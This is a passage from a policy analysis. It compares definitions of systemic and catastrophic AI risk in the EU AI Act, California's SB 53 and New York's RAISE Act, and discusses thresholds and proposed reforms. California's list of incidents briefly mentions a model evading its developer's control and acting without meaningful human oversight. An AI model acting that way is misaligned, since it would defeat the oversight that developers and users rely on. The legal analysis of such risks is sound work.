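The gap Keller and colleagues found is now about half closed. Supervisors in both the EU and the UK can oversee suppliers whose failure would halt financial services, but they mostly cannot oversee models that are reliably wrong at the same time.

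### Who must act on slow harms?

Under the laws compared here, nobody has a duty to prevent the shortage of accountants that follows when 1,000 firms stop training them. The model's provider must assess risks that meet the definition in Article 3(65), but can argue that this one doesn't. The duties on platforms don't apply because no platform is involved, and each accountancy firm is free to hire whom it likes.

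General employment law does not help much. EU law makes employers consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies, but a firm that only stops hiring trainees dismisses no one, so the duty does not apply. The applicants who lose out have no representatives at the firm.

The AI Act gives public bodies only a light role. According to Osborne Clarke, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, may issue opinions on trends such as competitiveness, the uptake of AI and digital skills. It could therefore warn about the loss of entry-level jobs, but it doesn't have to look for such losses, and nobody would have to respond to its warning.

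The Act's rule on AI literacy was the closest thing to a duty to address the gradual loss of human skill and judgement. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Under the Council of the European Union's final text of the Omnibus, they must instead take measures to support the development of that understanding, and the Commission and member states should help. According to the recital, the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and added to the compliance burden. That may well be true for small companies, but the change weakens an already limited obligation.

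Governments can act without a legal duty. They can subsidise training, change taxes or slow the use of AI in public services. Finance has a model that falls between a legal duty and purely voluntary action. The European Systemic Risk Board issues warnings and recommendations, and authorities that receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they haven't. A body with the same powers over employment and skills would not have to prove that any company was at fault. But it would need better data than anyone has now, and governments would still have to be willing to spend money on its recommendations.

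### Laws that count deaths and dollars

Some American states have avoided the term "systemic risk". California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, refers to "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

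- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct such as murder or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, instead used "critical harm", which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property, caused through such a weapon or through a crime a model committed largely on its own. The governor signed the bill that December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

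A number makes it much easier for people to agree on the meaning. An engineer, a judge and a journalist can all tell that a plan to poison a city's water would qualify and that a rude chatbot would not, without having to decide what "society as a whole" covers or whether a risk affects the market. The list of incidents also prevents confusion with job losses or bank failures, because it includes neither.

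California's law deals better than the AI Act with dangerous capabilities that spread to many models. It disregards information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. If ten cheap models can give the same help with a weapon as the best models, that help is still a catastrophic risk. Under the reading of the AI Act that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, the help might no longer be "specific" to the best models, and so no longer be a systemic risk.

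A drawback of California's definition is that it can cover a smaller harm and miss a larger one, because it counts each incident separately. A single incident that could kill 60 people can count as catastrophic, but a thousand separate incidents that kill ten people each do not, although 10,000 people die. Similarly, if a model cheats 1.5 million people out of $1,000 each, the losses total $1.5 billion, but a lawyer could argue that each fraud was a separate incident. New York's original wording did not refer to a single incident, which would have made that defence harder.

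Even with a numerical threshold, a developer must estimate in advance how many people might die and decide whether the risk is "material". The threshold specifies how bad the outcome must be but not how likely, which is usually the harder question for rare events.

Both states also combine the harm threshold with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The laboratory model has half that much, so none of the three invented models would be covered. Even with a hundred times more compute, the payments model would not be covered unless its failure involved one of the listed incidents. These laws are clearer than the EU's largely because they cover less.

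### Proposals to change the AI Act

Hacker and colleagues propose separating the meaning of systemic risk from the test for which models are covered. Under the AI Act, the payments model could then count as a systemic risk while its provider remained exempt. The separation alone would not change how that model is regulated, because none of the tests they suggest for coverage takes account of who depends on a model. The reform would also need a test of dependence, such as how many critical services use the model and how quickly they could replace it.

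Hacker and colleagues would also drop the requirement of a significant impact on the Union market. Until that happens, they want guidelines or a new recital to confirm their wider reading of it. In Article 3(65), the word "significant" describes the market impact, so if lawmakers deleted the whole phrase, any foreseeable negative effect on public health, however small, could satisfy that part of the definition. Lawmakers could prevent this by writing "significant negative effects".

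Their third change, removing the link to the most advanced models, would have the largest effect of the three, because discrimination and hallucination could then count as systemic risks without any comparison between models. Companies that already have duties under Article 55 would have more to assess, even if the list of covered models stayed the same. That is a drawback, but the extra work would fall on the few companies most able to do it.

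Changing the compute threshold is the easiest reform, but it has the least effect. Raising it to 10^26 would match the American states' threshold and exempt the laboratory model, while lowering it to 5 × 10^24 would cover the chatbot model. Covering the payments model would require a threshold below 10^24, which would also cover many models that nobody depends on. No compute threshold can distinguish the payments model from an identical model that nobody uses.

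Recital 111 suggests that thresholds could take account of how a company will place a model on the market and how many users it may affect. A lower compute threshold could therefore apply only to widely used models. In the three examples, a rule of 5 × 10^24 FLOP plus 45 million users would bring in the chatbot model without bringing in every other model of its size.

### Who can change what

The Commission can make some of these changes itself. According to a set of questions and answers from ITM (2025), most amendments to the Act need the full legislative procedure, but the Commission may adapt certain parts, including the compute threshold. It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also update the criteria in Annex XIII this way, so it could try to add substitutability.

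The Commission cannot amend Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider designated under a new criterion could argue that its model's risk still did not meet that definition, and it would have a strong case on the reading that Hacker and colleagues favour. Bringing the payments model securely under the rules therefore requires Parliament and the Council to amend the definition.

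The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It moved deadlines, added prohibitions and reorganised supervision, but appears to have left the definition of systemic risk unchanged. Hacker and colleagues report that the compute threshold is under scrutiny, but no delegated act seems to have changed it or Annex XIII. The Commission had not requested technical standards on general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament, so the Code of Practice remains the main practical guide.

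There are reasonable arguments for leaving the text as it is. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, and no court has interpreted them. Companies have built their procedures around the current wording. A court ruling or new guidelines might settle the meaning of "specific" sooner than another round of negotiations would. Financial supervisors also already have better tools for the payments model.

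The Commission may also be willing to read the current text broadly. According to Xinhua, its statement of 31 July said that providers of the most advanced models must address risks to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The Code's four specified risks do not include threats to fundamental rights, but they do include weapons, which Xinhua's list omits. A press statement has no legal force and the summary may be imprecise, but the list counts against the view that the Act covers only extreme dangers.

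Reopening Article 3(65) is also politically risky for people who want broader duties, because negotiators might narrow it instead. The Omnibus was meant to reduce burdens, and some critics think it did not go far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and regards overregulation as one of the Act's main problems.

These arguments are good reasons to wait before changing the definition, but weaker reasons to leave Annex XIII as it is. Adding a criterion on substitutability would need no new law and would not by itself change any model's classification. It would at least make the AI Office consider who depends on a model before deciding that it is too small to matter.
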